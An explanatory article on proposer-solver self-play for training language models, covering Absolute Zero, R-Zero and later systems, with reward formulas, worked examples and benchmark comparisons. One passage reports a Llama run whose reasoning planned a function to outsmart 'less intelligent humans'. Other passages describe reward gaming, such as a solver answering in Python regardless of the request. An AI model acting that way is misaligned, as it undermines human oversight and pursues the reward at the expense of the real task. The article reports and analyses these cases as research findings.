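# Language models that set their own reasoning problems: proposers rewarded for what the solver can learn

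## How one model sets problems for another

A proposer-solver system trains language models on problems that a language model wrote. One model, the proposer, writes a problem, and the solver, either a second model or the same model in a second role, attempts it several times. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns reward when the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. The best-known examples are R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Papers in the field also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer or teacher, and the solver a student.

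The way researchers train the solver explains why they reward the proposer for problems that the solver gets right about half the time.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so asking it the same question eight times can produce eight different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by scoring several sampled answers and updating the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more probable. For chat assistants, the score has usually come from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. The report named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable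 rewards.

The verifier can be a comparison with a known answer, a set of tests for code, or a proof checker such as Lean, so no person has to read the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), reports substantial gains from the method in mathematics and code. The method helps much less with creative writing or open-ended questions, where several answers may be good and no program can determine which ones are. Researchers call each sampled attempt a rollout, and the share of rollouts that the verifier marks correct is the solve rate.

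A widely used method for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group of rollouts on the same question, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older algorithms train a separate network to estimate the model's expected reward on a question. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

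Suppose the solver attempts a problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Correct out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

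A correct answer is reinforced most strongly when the other seven are wrong. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, each answer's reward equals the average (1 or 0), so the advantages are all zero and the eight rollouts use computation without changing the model.

Foster and Foerster (2025) argue in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* that policy-gradient methods in general, including GRPO, have nothing to learn from a question the model always solves or always fails. If the model always solves a question, every partial solution it writes will also end in success, so no next word is better than any other. The same reasoning applies to a question it always fails. Algorithms that estimate expected success with a learned network can still produce an update on such questions, but only because the estimate is slightly wrong.

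### Why a fixed set of problems goes stale

Foster and Foerster illustrate the point with three questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A model attempted each question eight times before training. It solved one about a business owner's weekly profit every time, solved one about a shop discount half the time, and never solved one about three kinds of fruit in a salad. At that point, the model could learn only from the discount question.

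As training continues, questions move from the middle group into the solved one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of questions the model answered correctly on every rollout kept rising. The system therefore keeps sampling until each training batch contains only questions with mixed results. Adding this step to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points.

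Filtering works as long as the pool still holds questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard dataset, 128 times. The model got 2,455 questions right every time and missed another 2,147 only one to seven times. Ordinary training on the whole set raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.9%. Training on 2,147 questions from a harder dataset, chosen because the model solved them about half the time, raised it to 44.0%.

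That is good evidence for fresh problems of the right difficulty, though another result in the same paper weakens the case a little. When Kim and colleagues started the model off from the opening lines of its own rare wrong solutions, the nearly exhausted MATH questions yielded 44.5%, so the model can apparently still learn from old problems. The improvement eventually levelled off and resumed only after the researchers collected new failures from the updated model.

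People can write new problems, but *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) remarks on how much human effort already goes into producing datasets of suitable difficulty for the newest models. Conventional programs can also write them. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) used puzzle generators with adjustable settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains and how large they are, and steered the settings toward puzzles that the current model solved only sometimes. On one task, over a long run, this method reached 71.8, against 33.3 for a baseline that had stopped improving. But someone has to write each generator, and it produces only the kind of puzzle it was written for.

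A language model doesn't have this restriction, because it can write a problem about anything it can describe. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) add in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that methods that don't need answer labels still need well-formed questions, so people have to write questions instead of labelling answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that human-written tasks may offer little to a system that has surpassed human ability, but the practical argument for having models write problems doesn't depend on that forecast.

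### The loop, with one Python task

Take a task of a kind that Zhao and colleagues use, in which the solver must predict what a program returns. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks, along with an instruction to write something different, and produces this program with the input `"planet"`:

```python
def f(s):
    out = ""
    for i, c in enumerate(s):
        if i % 3 == 0:
            out = c + out
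        else:
            out = out + c
    return out
```

To check the program, a Python interpreter runs it on the input. The system throws out a program that crashes, uses a forbidden package or returns different results on two runs. This one returns `"nplaet"`, because the letters in positions 0 and 3 go to the front and the rest go to the back. That string becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't have to know the answer. This avoids a problem that Chen and colleagues raise. When the proposer and solver start from the same model, they are prone to the same mistakes, so an answer key from the proposer is no more reliable than the solver's own attempt.

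The solver now gets the program and the input but not the output, and has to trace the loop in words. The interpreter compares each answer with the key. If three of the solver's eight rollouts end in the correct output, `"nplaet"`, and the other five get a letter wrong, the solve rate is three in eight.

Both roles then learn from the result. Under group-relative training, each of the solver's correct rollouts has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, as in the table. The proposer receives a positive reward because the solve rate is strictly between zero and one, so it becomes more likely to write tasks like this one. It would have received no reward if the solve rate had been 0 or 8 out of 8. Once the solver can trace such loops reliably, the proposer no longer receives a reward for them, and its training favours tasks that are now difficult for the solver.

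Absolute Zero departs from this outline by comparing rewards across all tasks of the same type and role, whereas GRPO compares them among answers to the same question. A task that the solver always gets right can therefore produce an update in a given batch, but these updates cancel out on average and mostly add noise.

If the proposer writes a mathematics problem in plain English with no known answer, an interpreter cannot determine the answer as it can the output of a program. For such problems, R-Zero and several later systems use a pseudo-label, which is the solver's own most frequent answer treated as correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists ways of bringing in outside information: R-Few guides the proposer with labelled examples, and SPICE draws its questions and reference answers from documents.

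### Origins in mazes and simulated robots

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) used the loop before it was applied to language models. It gave one simulated agent two separate policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, perhaps flipping a light switch and opening a door, and then stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, after the environment resets, repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step it takes. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_B and t_A are the times Bob and Alice take.

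Alice therefore gains when Bob fails outright, unlike the proposers in most language-model systems. Two features keep the tasks reasonable. Alice's reward subtracts the time she takes herself, which favours the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. She also sets each task by performing it, so in the reset version the task is certainly possible. The paper argues that in small deterministic worlds, training can settle only when Bob has learned the quickest route between any two states, and Alice then gets no reward.

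In the experiments, Alice did build something like a course of lessons. In a maze with a light, a key and a door, its tasks at first involved no objects, then one, then two and three. In a simple hallway, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob early on but held it back later, because it never set long journeys. On a simulated swimming task, Bob's practice brought reward earlier than two leading exploration methods did, although the final level was similar to that of one of them. The benefit also depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the target task. When the researchers changed how often the maze began in darkness, a version of the game that had worked well could become nearly useless. Alice's reward could not correct for this because it does not depend on the target task.

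Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a proposer that earned no reward. After each round of practice, they labelled a goal as suitable if the agent had reached it between 10% and 90% of the time. They then trained a generative network to produce more goals like the suitable ones. With a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, the generated goals moved along the corridor as the robot improved. About a fifth of them were suitable at any time, and that was enough for the robot to learn faster than it did with random goals, many of which it could not reach. It also learned faster than with the researchers' adaptation of asymmetric self-play, which requires training Alice as well.

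Later work on control returned to rewarding the proposer. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) rewarded a teacher for setting goals that were challenging but feasible for its student, in environments that changed every episode. In 2021, OpenAI applied asymmetric self-play to robotic manipulation, rewarding the proposer whenever the solver failed.

Chen and colleagues applied the scheme to language models. Their proposer receives only a topic, and it earns a reward of 1 when the solver's answers neither all agree nor all differ. For programming problems, it earns the reward when the solver passes some of the proposer's unit tests but not all of them. Early in training the proposer wrote "563 + 247 − 189". Twenty steps later it wrote "384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111", which is harder and doesn't have a whole-number answer. The solver, a model with three billion parameters, improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on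 three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. When rewarded only for format, it reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so less than a third of the improvement on linear equations depended on the solver's reward for agreeing with the majority answer.

The move to language also removed a safeguard. Alice could set only tasks that it had just carried out, whereas a language model can write a question that is ambiguous, contradictory or missing a number. An interpreter restores much of this protection for code, but a majority vote does not, because the solver's answers to an ambiguous question may well split three to five.

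Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward in principle as the improvement they expect from training on a task, but they compute it from the solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026), which presents a more recent proposer-solver system, argues that success rate alone cannot distinguish between tasks that contribute differently to the abilities researchers want. Experiments can test whether a reward of this kind finds problems worth learning from. Sukhbaatar and colleagues refer to intrinsic motivation in their title, which raises the separate question of whether such a reward makes the proposer resemble an autotelic learner, one that sets its own goals and pursues them out of interest.

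## Absolute Zero and R-Zero, step by step

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ mainly in how they get the answers used to grade the solver. Absolute Zero runs code to get them, while R-Zero takes a vote among the solver's own answers. If the vote is wrong, the solver trains on a wrong answer, so R-Zero filters its problems much more strictly.

### Three tasks from one program

Zhao and colleagues call the general idea of training on self-written tasks Absolute Zero, and their system the Absolute Zero Reasoner. One language model both proposes and solves the tasks, with different instructions for each role. Each task comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The system hides one of the three and asks the solver for it. The solver predicts the output in deduction, finds an input in abduction, and writes the program in induction.

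This program is a rewritten version of one of their examples:

```python
def f(numbers):
    table = [2, 3, 1, 0, 4]     # what 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 turn into
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += table[n]
    return total
```

Suppose the proposer first wrote it for a deduction task, with `[4, 1]` as the input. The interpreter maps 4 to 4 and 1 to 3, adds the results and returns 7. The solver then receives the program and `[4, 1]`, and its answer is correct if Python treats it as equal to 7. Because the check compares values rather than text, the order of the elements doesn't matter when the output is a set.

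For abduction, the solver receives the program and the output 7, and has to find any input that produces 7, not necessarily `[4, 1]`. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's list, and the answer is correct if the result is 7. `[3, 0, 2, 4]` and `[2, 2, 0, 1]` both work. Because the program replaces 3 with 0, adding any number of 3s to a correct list gives another correct list. The solver tends to use trial and error on these tasks, and its answers grew more in length over training than they did on the other two kinds of task.

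Induction takes more preparation. The proposer receives the finished program and writes ten inputs for it, along with a message to the solver. The interpreter computes the ten outputs, and the solver sees the message and the first five pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| `[0]` | 2 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | 4 |
| `[4, 1]` | 7 |
| `[2, 1, 0]` | 6 |
| `[3, 0, 2, 4]` | 7 |

The solver has to write a program that also gives the right outputs for the five inputs it hasn't seen, such as `[1, 1, 1]`, for which the output is 9. The message can include hints, but here it contained only a request for the rule and the fact that the function turns a list of integers into one integer. The solver can still find the rule by guessing that each number has a fixed value and that the function adds these values. The five visible pairs then become five equations with five unknowns, and their only solution is the replacement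 table in the program. Many other programs also fit the visible pairs, including one that lists them as special cases, but that one fails on the hidden inputs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a fourth kind of task, in which the solver predicted the error a faulty program would raise. They left it out because it required more computation and didn't noticeably change the results.

### A training step in Absolute Zero

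The system keeps three buffers of past tasks, one for each kind. It starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. Before any training, the model writes more programs until it has four batches' worth of valid triplets, and the deduction and abduction buffers both begin with this set. The model then writes inputs and messages for some of the same programs to fill the induction buffer. After that, each training step runs roughly like this:

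```python
for step in range(500):
    for kind in ("deduction", "abduction"):
        for _ in range(64):
            examples = sample(buffer[kind], 6)
            program, x = model.propose(kind, examples)
            if passes_checks(program, x):
                buffer[kind].add((program, x, run(program, x)))

    for _ in range(64):
        program = sample_program(buffer["deduction"], buffer["abduction"])
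        inputs, message = model.propose("induction", program)
        if all(passes_checks(program, x) for x in inputs):
            pairs = [(x, run(program, x)) for x in inputs]
            buffer["induction"].add((program, pairs, message))

    for kind in ("deduction", "abduction", "induction"):
        tasks = new_valid_tasks(kind)       # topped up to 64 from the buffer
        answers[kind] = model.solve(tasks)

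    model.update(proposer_rewards, solver_rewards)
```

The proposer's instructions describe the task as an IQ test, call for a program that takes several steps of reasoning to follow, and list difficulty and creativity among the criteria. Some of the pressure toward harder programs therefore comes from these instructions rather than the reward.

The function `passes_checks` stands for the three tests that the `"planet"` program had to pass. The 15 banned modules include `subprocess`, which can start other programs on the machine, and `random` and `time`, which can make the output vary. Zhao and colleagues run each program only twice to save computation, so a program whose output changes only occasionally can still pass.

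Absolute Zero adds every valid task to a buffer, whatever reward the task earns. It later draws from its buffers uniformly at random, both to provide examples and to fill the solver's batch when the proposer has produced too few valid tasks. Tasks that were trivial or impossible can therefore come back. The reward changes what the proposer is likely to write in future, but it doesn't affect which stored tasks are drawn.

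To calculate the proposer's reward, the solver attempts each new task eight times. If *s* is the solve rate, the reward is:

- 0, if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − *s*, otherwise

If the solver succeeds in three of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.625. A single success raises the reward to 0.875, so the proposer gains most from tasks the solver nearly always fails.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. A proposal that fails any of the checks counts as a format error and also earns −1. Since a valid task earns at least 0, a proposer that still writes many broken programs can raise its reward considerably just by making them run.

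A single update then changes the model's parameters using the results from both roles. Each batch has 64 responses for each combination of role and task type, or 384 in total. The eight attempts are for estimating difficulty, and in the listed settings the update itself uses only one solver answer per task. Since there is no group of answers to the same question, the average has to come from all the tasks of the same role and type.

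If 40 of the 64 deduction answers in a batch are right, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one has −1.29, regardless of how hard the task was. Under GRPO, a correct answer to a task that the solver usually fails would get a much larger advantage.

### R-Zero replaces the interpreter with a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model, which become the proposer and the solver. They train the two in turn, and keep one fixed while the other learns:

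```python
proposer, solver = copy(base), copy(base)

for iteration in range(3):
    for _ in range(5):                        # the solver stays fixed
        questions = proposer.write_batch()
        for q in questions:
            label, count = majority(solver.answer(q, n=10))
            p = count / 10
            reward[q] = max(0, 1 - 2*abs(p - 0.5) - repetition(q, questions))
        proposer.update(reward)

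    training_set = []                         # the proposer stays fixed
    for q in proposer.write(8000):
        label, count = majority(solver.answer(q, n=10))
        if 3 <= count <= 7:
            training_set.append((q, label))

    for _ in range(15):
        solver.update(training_set)           # reward 1 for matching the label
```

The prompt describes the proposer as an expert setter of competition problems and requests a problem, from any field of mathematics, that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. It also requests the final answer, but training never uses that answer and takes the solver's vote as the label.

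To see how the vote works, suppose the proposer writes, "How many positive divisors of 360 are multiples of 6 but not of 12?" The correct answer is 4, because only 6, 18, 30 and 90 qualify. The solver makes ten attempts. In five it overlooks the second condition and answers 12, in four it answers 4, and in one it answers 8. The most frequent answer is 12, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label.

The proposer's reward depends on the majority answer's share of the votes, *p*:

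r = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

Here *p* is 0.5, so the reward is 1, the maximum. If nine of the ten answers had agreed, the reward would have been 0.2, and if all ten had agreed, it would have been 0. The reward doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is correct, so here the proposer earns the maximum even though the solver gave a wrong answer more often than the correct one.

R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. The proposer always receives the same prompt, which lists no earlier problems to avoid, so nothing else discourages it from repeating one successful question. The penalty groups similar questions within a batch using BLEU, a machine-translation measure of overlapping wording. Each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-copies, each loses 0.25, while a unique question in a batch of 128 loses less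 than 0.01. A question without the required tags earns 0.

The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat a problem from an earlier batch. It also may not treat two problems as similar if they have the same mathematics but different wording. Still, the penalty appears to matter a good deal, since the solver's mathematics average after three iterations was 49.07 with it and 45.76 without it.

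After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if the majority answer appears between three and seven times. Huang and colleagues use this filter to remove questions that are too easy or too hard, as well as many ambiguous ones, since there is often little agreement among the answers to a badly posed question. When they trained the solver without the filter, its average score fell to 47.35 in mathematics, and from 31.15 to 26.69 on three tests of general reasoning.

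The filter can't detect when the most common answer is wrong. In the divisor example, 12 appears five times, so the question enters the training set with the wrong label. During the solver's 15 updates, each answer of 12 gets a reward of 1 and each answer of 4 gets 0, which trains the solver to ignore the words "but not of 12". The method therefore depends on the majority answer usually being right, which becomes less likely as the questions get harder.

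Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which one model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Its average mathematics score peaked at 47.31, compared with 49.12 for two separate models. In the first iteration, 63.4% of its pseudo-labels were correct according to Gemini, Google's language model, compared with 71.0% for the two-model version. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident about problems it set itself. This is less of a risk in Absolute Zero, because the interpreter's output doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

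### Benchmark results

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments use two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. One is the general base model, and the other, known as the coder, had extra training on code. Huang and colleagues' most prominent result uses Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from a later generation. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

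| System and starting model | Before | After | Gain | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 10.9 | main results table |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 15.2 | main results table |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 49.07 | 6.49 | training curves; gain also in the abstract |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 49.93 | 7.36 | main results table |
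| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 54.69 | 5.51 | running text |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 53.72 | 5.08 | main results table |

The two systems' average scores aren't comparable. Absolute Zero's average covers six benchmarks, while R-Zero's also includes GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base already scored 87.79 before training.

Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics are striking because its training tasks were all about code. Zhao and colleagues report that earlier models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The Absolute Zero models improved less on coding benchmarks than in mathematics, by 3.2 points for the base model and 5.0 for the coder.

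The claim that the system outperformed models trained on human data rests on a combined average for coding and mathematics, where the coder version scored 50.4 and the best earlier model scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, the coder version scored 39.1, lower than several models trained on human-written mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 problems, scored 41.6, and the best of these models scored 45.8.

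The base model's mathematics average was 32.0 instead of 38.4 when it trained on deduction tasks alone. It was 33.1 when the proposer no longer saw examples from the buffer, which suggests that the buffer helps keep the tasks varied. Larger models gained more. The combined averages of coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used human-written problems.

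At step 132 of the Llama run, the model's reasoning included a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function that would outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems still need human oversight. The prompt had asked for a difficult program to test someone's intelligence, so the passage may be an exaggeration of those instructions rather than evidence of a new aim.

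R-Zero's scores differ between tables, but by too little to put the improvement in doubt. The seven scores in the main results table average 49.93 for the 4B model, so the 49.07 behind the abstract's figure must come from a separate evaluation or a different calculation. But discrepancies of about one point make small differences between methods hard to interpret. In the main results table, R-Zero leads Absolute Zero by 3.5 points on the 4B model and by 1.0 on the 8B model. The 8B lead is about as large as the gap between the text and the table for R-Zero's own 8B score.

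The results for general reasoning are less consistent. The 4B model's gain is 7.54 points in the abstract but 4.81 in the corresponding table, where the average rises from 26.34 to 31.15. The untrained model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, is 50.58 in that table and 37.38 in another.

Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on a labelled mathematics dataset and obtained an average of 48.99. In the same set of results, three iterations of R-Zero, without any human-written problems, gave almost the same average, 49.07. Using R-Zero first and the labelled data afterwards gave 51.34.

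### What these gains leave open

Each gain is the difference between a model's performance before training and its performance after the whole procedure. Besides the proposer, that procedure includes many reinforcement learning updates, practice in giving answers in the expected format and, in R-Zero, a difficulty filter. A benchmark average can't show how much each part contributed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a reward for format alone accounted for a large part of the gain.

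An experiment in R-Zero suggests that the subject of the problems matters less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write mathematics, so the proposer could also write questions about logic or common sense. The 8B model's seven mathematics scores then averaged 54.3, compared with 53.7 under the original prompt, and the 4B model's averaged 49.6 instead of 49.9. The freer prompt may still have produced plenty of mathematics, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the proposer succeeds by finding the mathematics problems that the solver needs. Absolute Zero and R-Zero also each tested an untrained proposer, and the solver still improved.

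Some of the gain depends on the starting model. R-Zero used the same reward with OctoThinker, a family of models derived from Llama, and raised the average mathematics scores of the 3B and 8B versions by 2.7 and 2.1 points, well below the gains for Qwen. Because the same reward can produce such different gains, a large gain is weak evidence that the reward is good.

The measured gain also varies between evaluations, even with the same model and benchmarks. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) re-ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base with the same seven mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 44.31 before training to 48.36 at R-Zero's best checkpoint, a gain of 4.05 points rather than 6.49 or 7.36. Much of the difference comes from the untrained model, which scored 75.6 on MATH500 in their evaluation and 68.2 in the original one. The re-run still confirms that R-Zero improves this model.

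Some of the benchmarks are also very small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the Absolute Zero coder's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% is four more correct answers. One extra correct answer on AIME raises the average over six benchmarks by more than half a point.

A mathematics average also doesn't show losses in other skills. When Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-ran R-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base for *G-Zero*, the model's AIME 2025 score rose from 7.19 to 13.34, but its score on the strictest measure of an instruction-following test fell from 43.07 to 37.56. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, R-Zero lowered the average over chat, instruction-following and mathematics from 42.77 to 40.89. These runs updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have affected the results, but they are a reason to doubt that R-Zero improves reasoning in every model.

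An experiment can show that the proposer's reward caused an improvement only if it changes that reward and keeps the model, the solver's training and the evaluation the same.

### Later systems for writing, vision and household tasks

Several systems from 2026 keep the loop but replace the solve rate, which has no clear meaning for tasks without a single correct answer.

In J-Zero, a third model, the judge, scores the solver's answers to open-ended requests, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the scores are low. Chu and colleagues also train the judge, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it, for example because the solver built it up from smaller subtasks. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.58 to 20.81 over ten iterations, compared with 16.37 when the judge stayed fixed. The system still draws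 on outside preference data, because the judge began as an existing reward model.

G-Zero uses no judge. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and its reward measures how much reading the hint lowers the probability the solver gives to its own unaided answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues then train the solver to prefer the answer it gives with the hint. The gains after two rounds were modest, with the average score for Qwen3-8B-Base rising from 33.95 to 35.43. No outside check establishes that the answer with the hint is better.

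*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts R-Zero to questions about images that a model can examine with Python tools. The proposer's reward is the solver's accuracy with the tools minus its accuracy without them, which favours questions where the tools help. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score on seven visual benchmarks from 36.6 to 43.7, while R-Zero's reward raised it to 42.2 in the same setting.

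In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer acts in a simulated household or a set of apps, then sets a task based on what it did. In one late example, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back, then set a task that combined cooling and putting away. This restores the safeguard that Alice's tasks had in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' mazes.

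## What the learnability reward measures, by calculation

A proposer's reward is a formula applied to a handful of solver attempts, so basic probability is enough to work out which problems it favours, without training a model. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns most from tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. In R-Zero, it earns more from a question with three equally plausible answers than from a well-posed question that the solver gets right half the time. Researchers usually describe the favoured problems as neither too easy nor too hard, which only roughly matches these results.

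### Where each reward peaks

Let *p* be the solver's true chance of success on a task. Absolute Zero estimates it from eight attempts, and the proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the observed solve rate, unless *s* is 0 or 1. Over many repetitions, 1 − *s* averages 1 − *p*. The exception at *s* = 1 changes nothing, because 1 − *s* is already zero there. The exception at *s* = 0 takes away a reward of 1, which the proposer would otherwise receive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that all *n* attempts fail. The expected reward is therefore:

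(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 8, the expected reward is largest at *p* ≈ 0.26, where it equals 0.65. It is 0.50 at *p* = 0.5, and also 0.50 for a task that the solver gets right only 11% of the time. One success in eight gives the highest single reward, but when *p* is very low the solver usually fails all eight attempts, which gives a reward of zero.

The solve rate at which the reward peaks depends on the number of attempts. It would be exactly 0.5 with two attempts, 0.17 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. Using more attempts to measure the solve rate more accurately would therefore push the proposer toward harder tasks, because the rule against impossible tasks would apply less often. The same holds for other systems that use this formula, which *CompassPlay* describes as a common choice.

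R-Zero's reward peaks at one half by design. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) put this reward into Absolute Zero, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%, so the peak at one half doesn't make it the better formula. Theoretical work often uses *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0, which also peaks at one half. If a system estimates this variance as *s*(1 − *s*), the number of attempts changes the size of the reward but not where it peaks.

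*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removes the protection against impossible tasks. The proposer's reward is minus the solver's average reward, which makes the game zero-sum. On a task with right and wrong answers, the proposer would do best when the solver never succeeds. Kuba and colleagues applied the scheme to general instructions, with a reward model scoring the solver's responses. After 1,000 iterations, one of the proposer's requests was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

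A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the proposer from writing gibberish, but some runs still degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added the rating to both roles' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum. In their main experiment, which used a different reward model, the rating made little difference. The version with the rating won 40.6% of comparisons against the untrained model, and the purely zero-sum version 40.1%.

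Chen and colleagues' rule gives the proposer the full reward if the solver's four attempts neither all agree nor all differ, and nothing otherwise. If the solver's wrong answers never coincide, this requires two or three correct answers, and the expected reward peaks at *p* ≈ 0.63, so the rule favours fairly easy questions. Their rule for programming gives the full reward when the solver's program passes some but not all of the proposer's five unit tests, so it can reward the proposer's mistakes. If one test has a wrong expected output, a correct program passes only the other four, and the proposer receives the full reward.

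*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PasoDoble, a system in which the proposer writes the answers as well as the questions. The proposer first reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical text, which is meant to make its answers more reliable. Its reward for a question is 1.1 − *p*, plus up to 0.2 if the question differs from recent ones, but it gets nothing if *p* is 0.2 or less. Zhang and colleagues included this cut-off because the answer key may be wrong when the solver's answers almost never match it. The reward is highest for questions just above the cut-off, close to those whose answer keys are most suspect.

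PasoDoble raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.3 to 51.2. An initial stage of supervised training had already raised it to 41.5, so the proposer and solver can account for about ten points of the 16-point gain.

The table compares expected rewards on a well-posed question. It assumes that the solver's wrong answers all differ, and it leaves out bonuses and penalties for variety.

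| Reward | Attempts | *p* = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Peak at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 8 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| R-Zero | 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Variance, *p*(1 − *p*) | exact rate | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Language Self-Play, zero-sum | any number | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 4 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
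| PasoDoble | exact rate | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | just above 0.2 |

The rewards are on different scales, so only the relative values within each row matter. A question with a 25% success rate is close to ideal for Absolute Zero and PasoDoble but earns little more than a third of the maximum reward under Chen and colleagues' rule.

### The argument for one half

Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's peak in an appendix, with a result from Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a solver trains on one question. It earns 1 for a correct answer and pays a penalty of β times its divergence from the model it started as. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. The best possible solver under these terms multiplies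 the starting model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and changes nothing else. Bae and colleagues give a lower bound on the divergence between the starting model and this optimum:

KL ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / (2β²)

The bound is largest at *p* = ½. Huang and colleagues treat the divergence as a measure of how much the solver can still learn from a question, and conclude that the proposer should aim for questions the solver answers correctly half the time.

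However, the inequality doesn't hold in general. Bae and colleagues also derive the exact divergence, ln(1 − *p* + *p* exp(1/β)) − *p*/β. With β = 1 and *p* = ½, this is 0.120, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The two expressions are close only when β is large, which means a heavy penalty for change.

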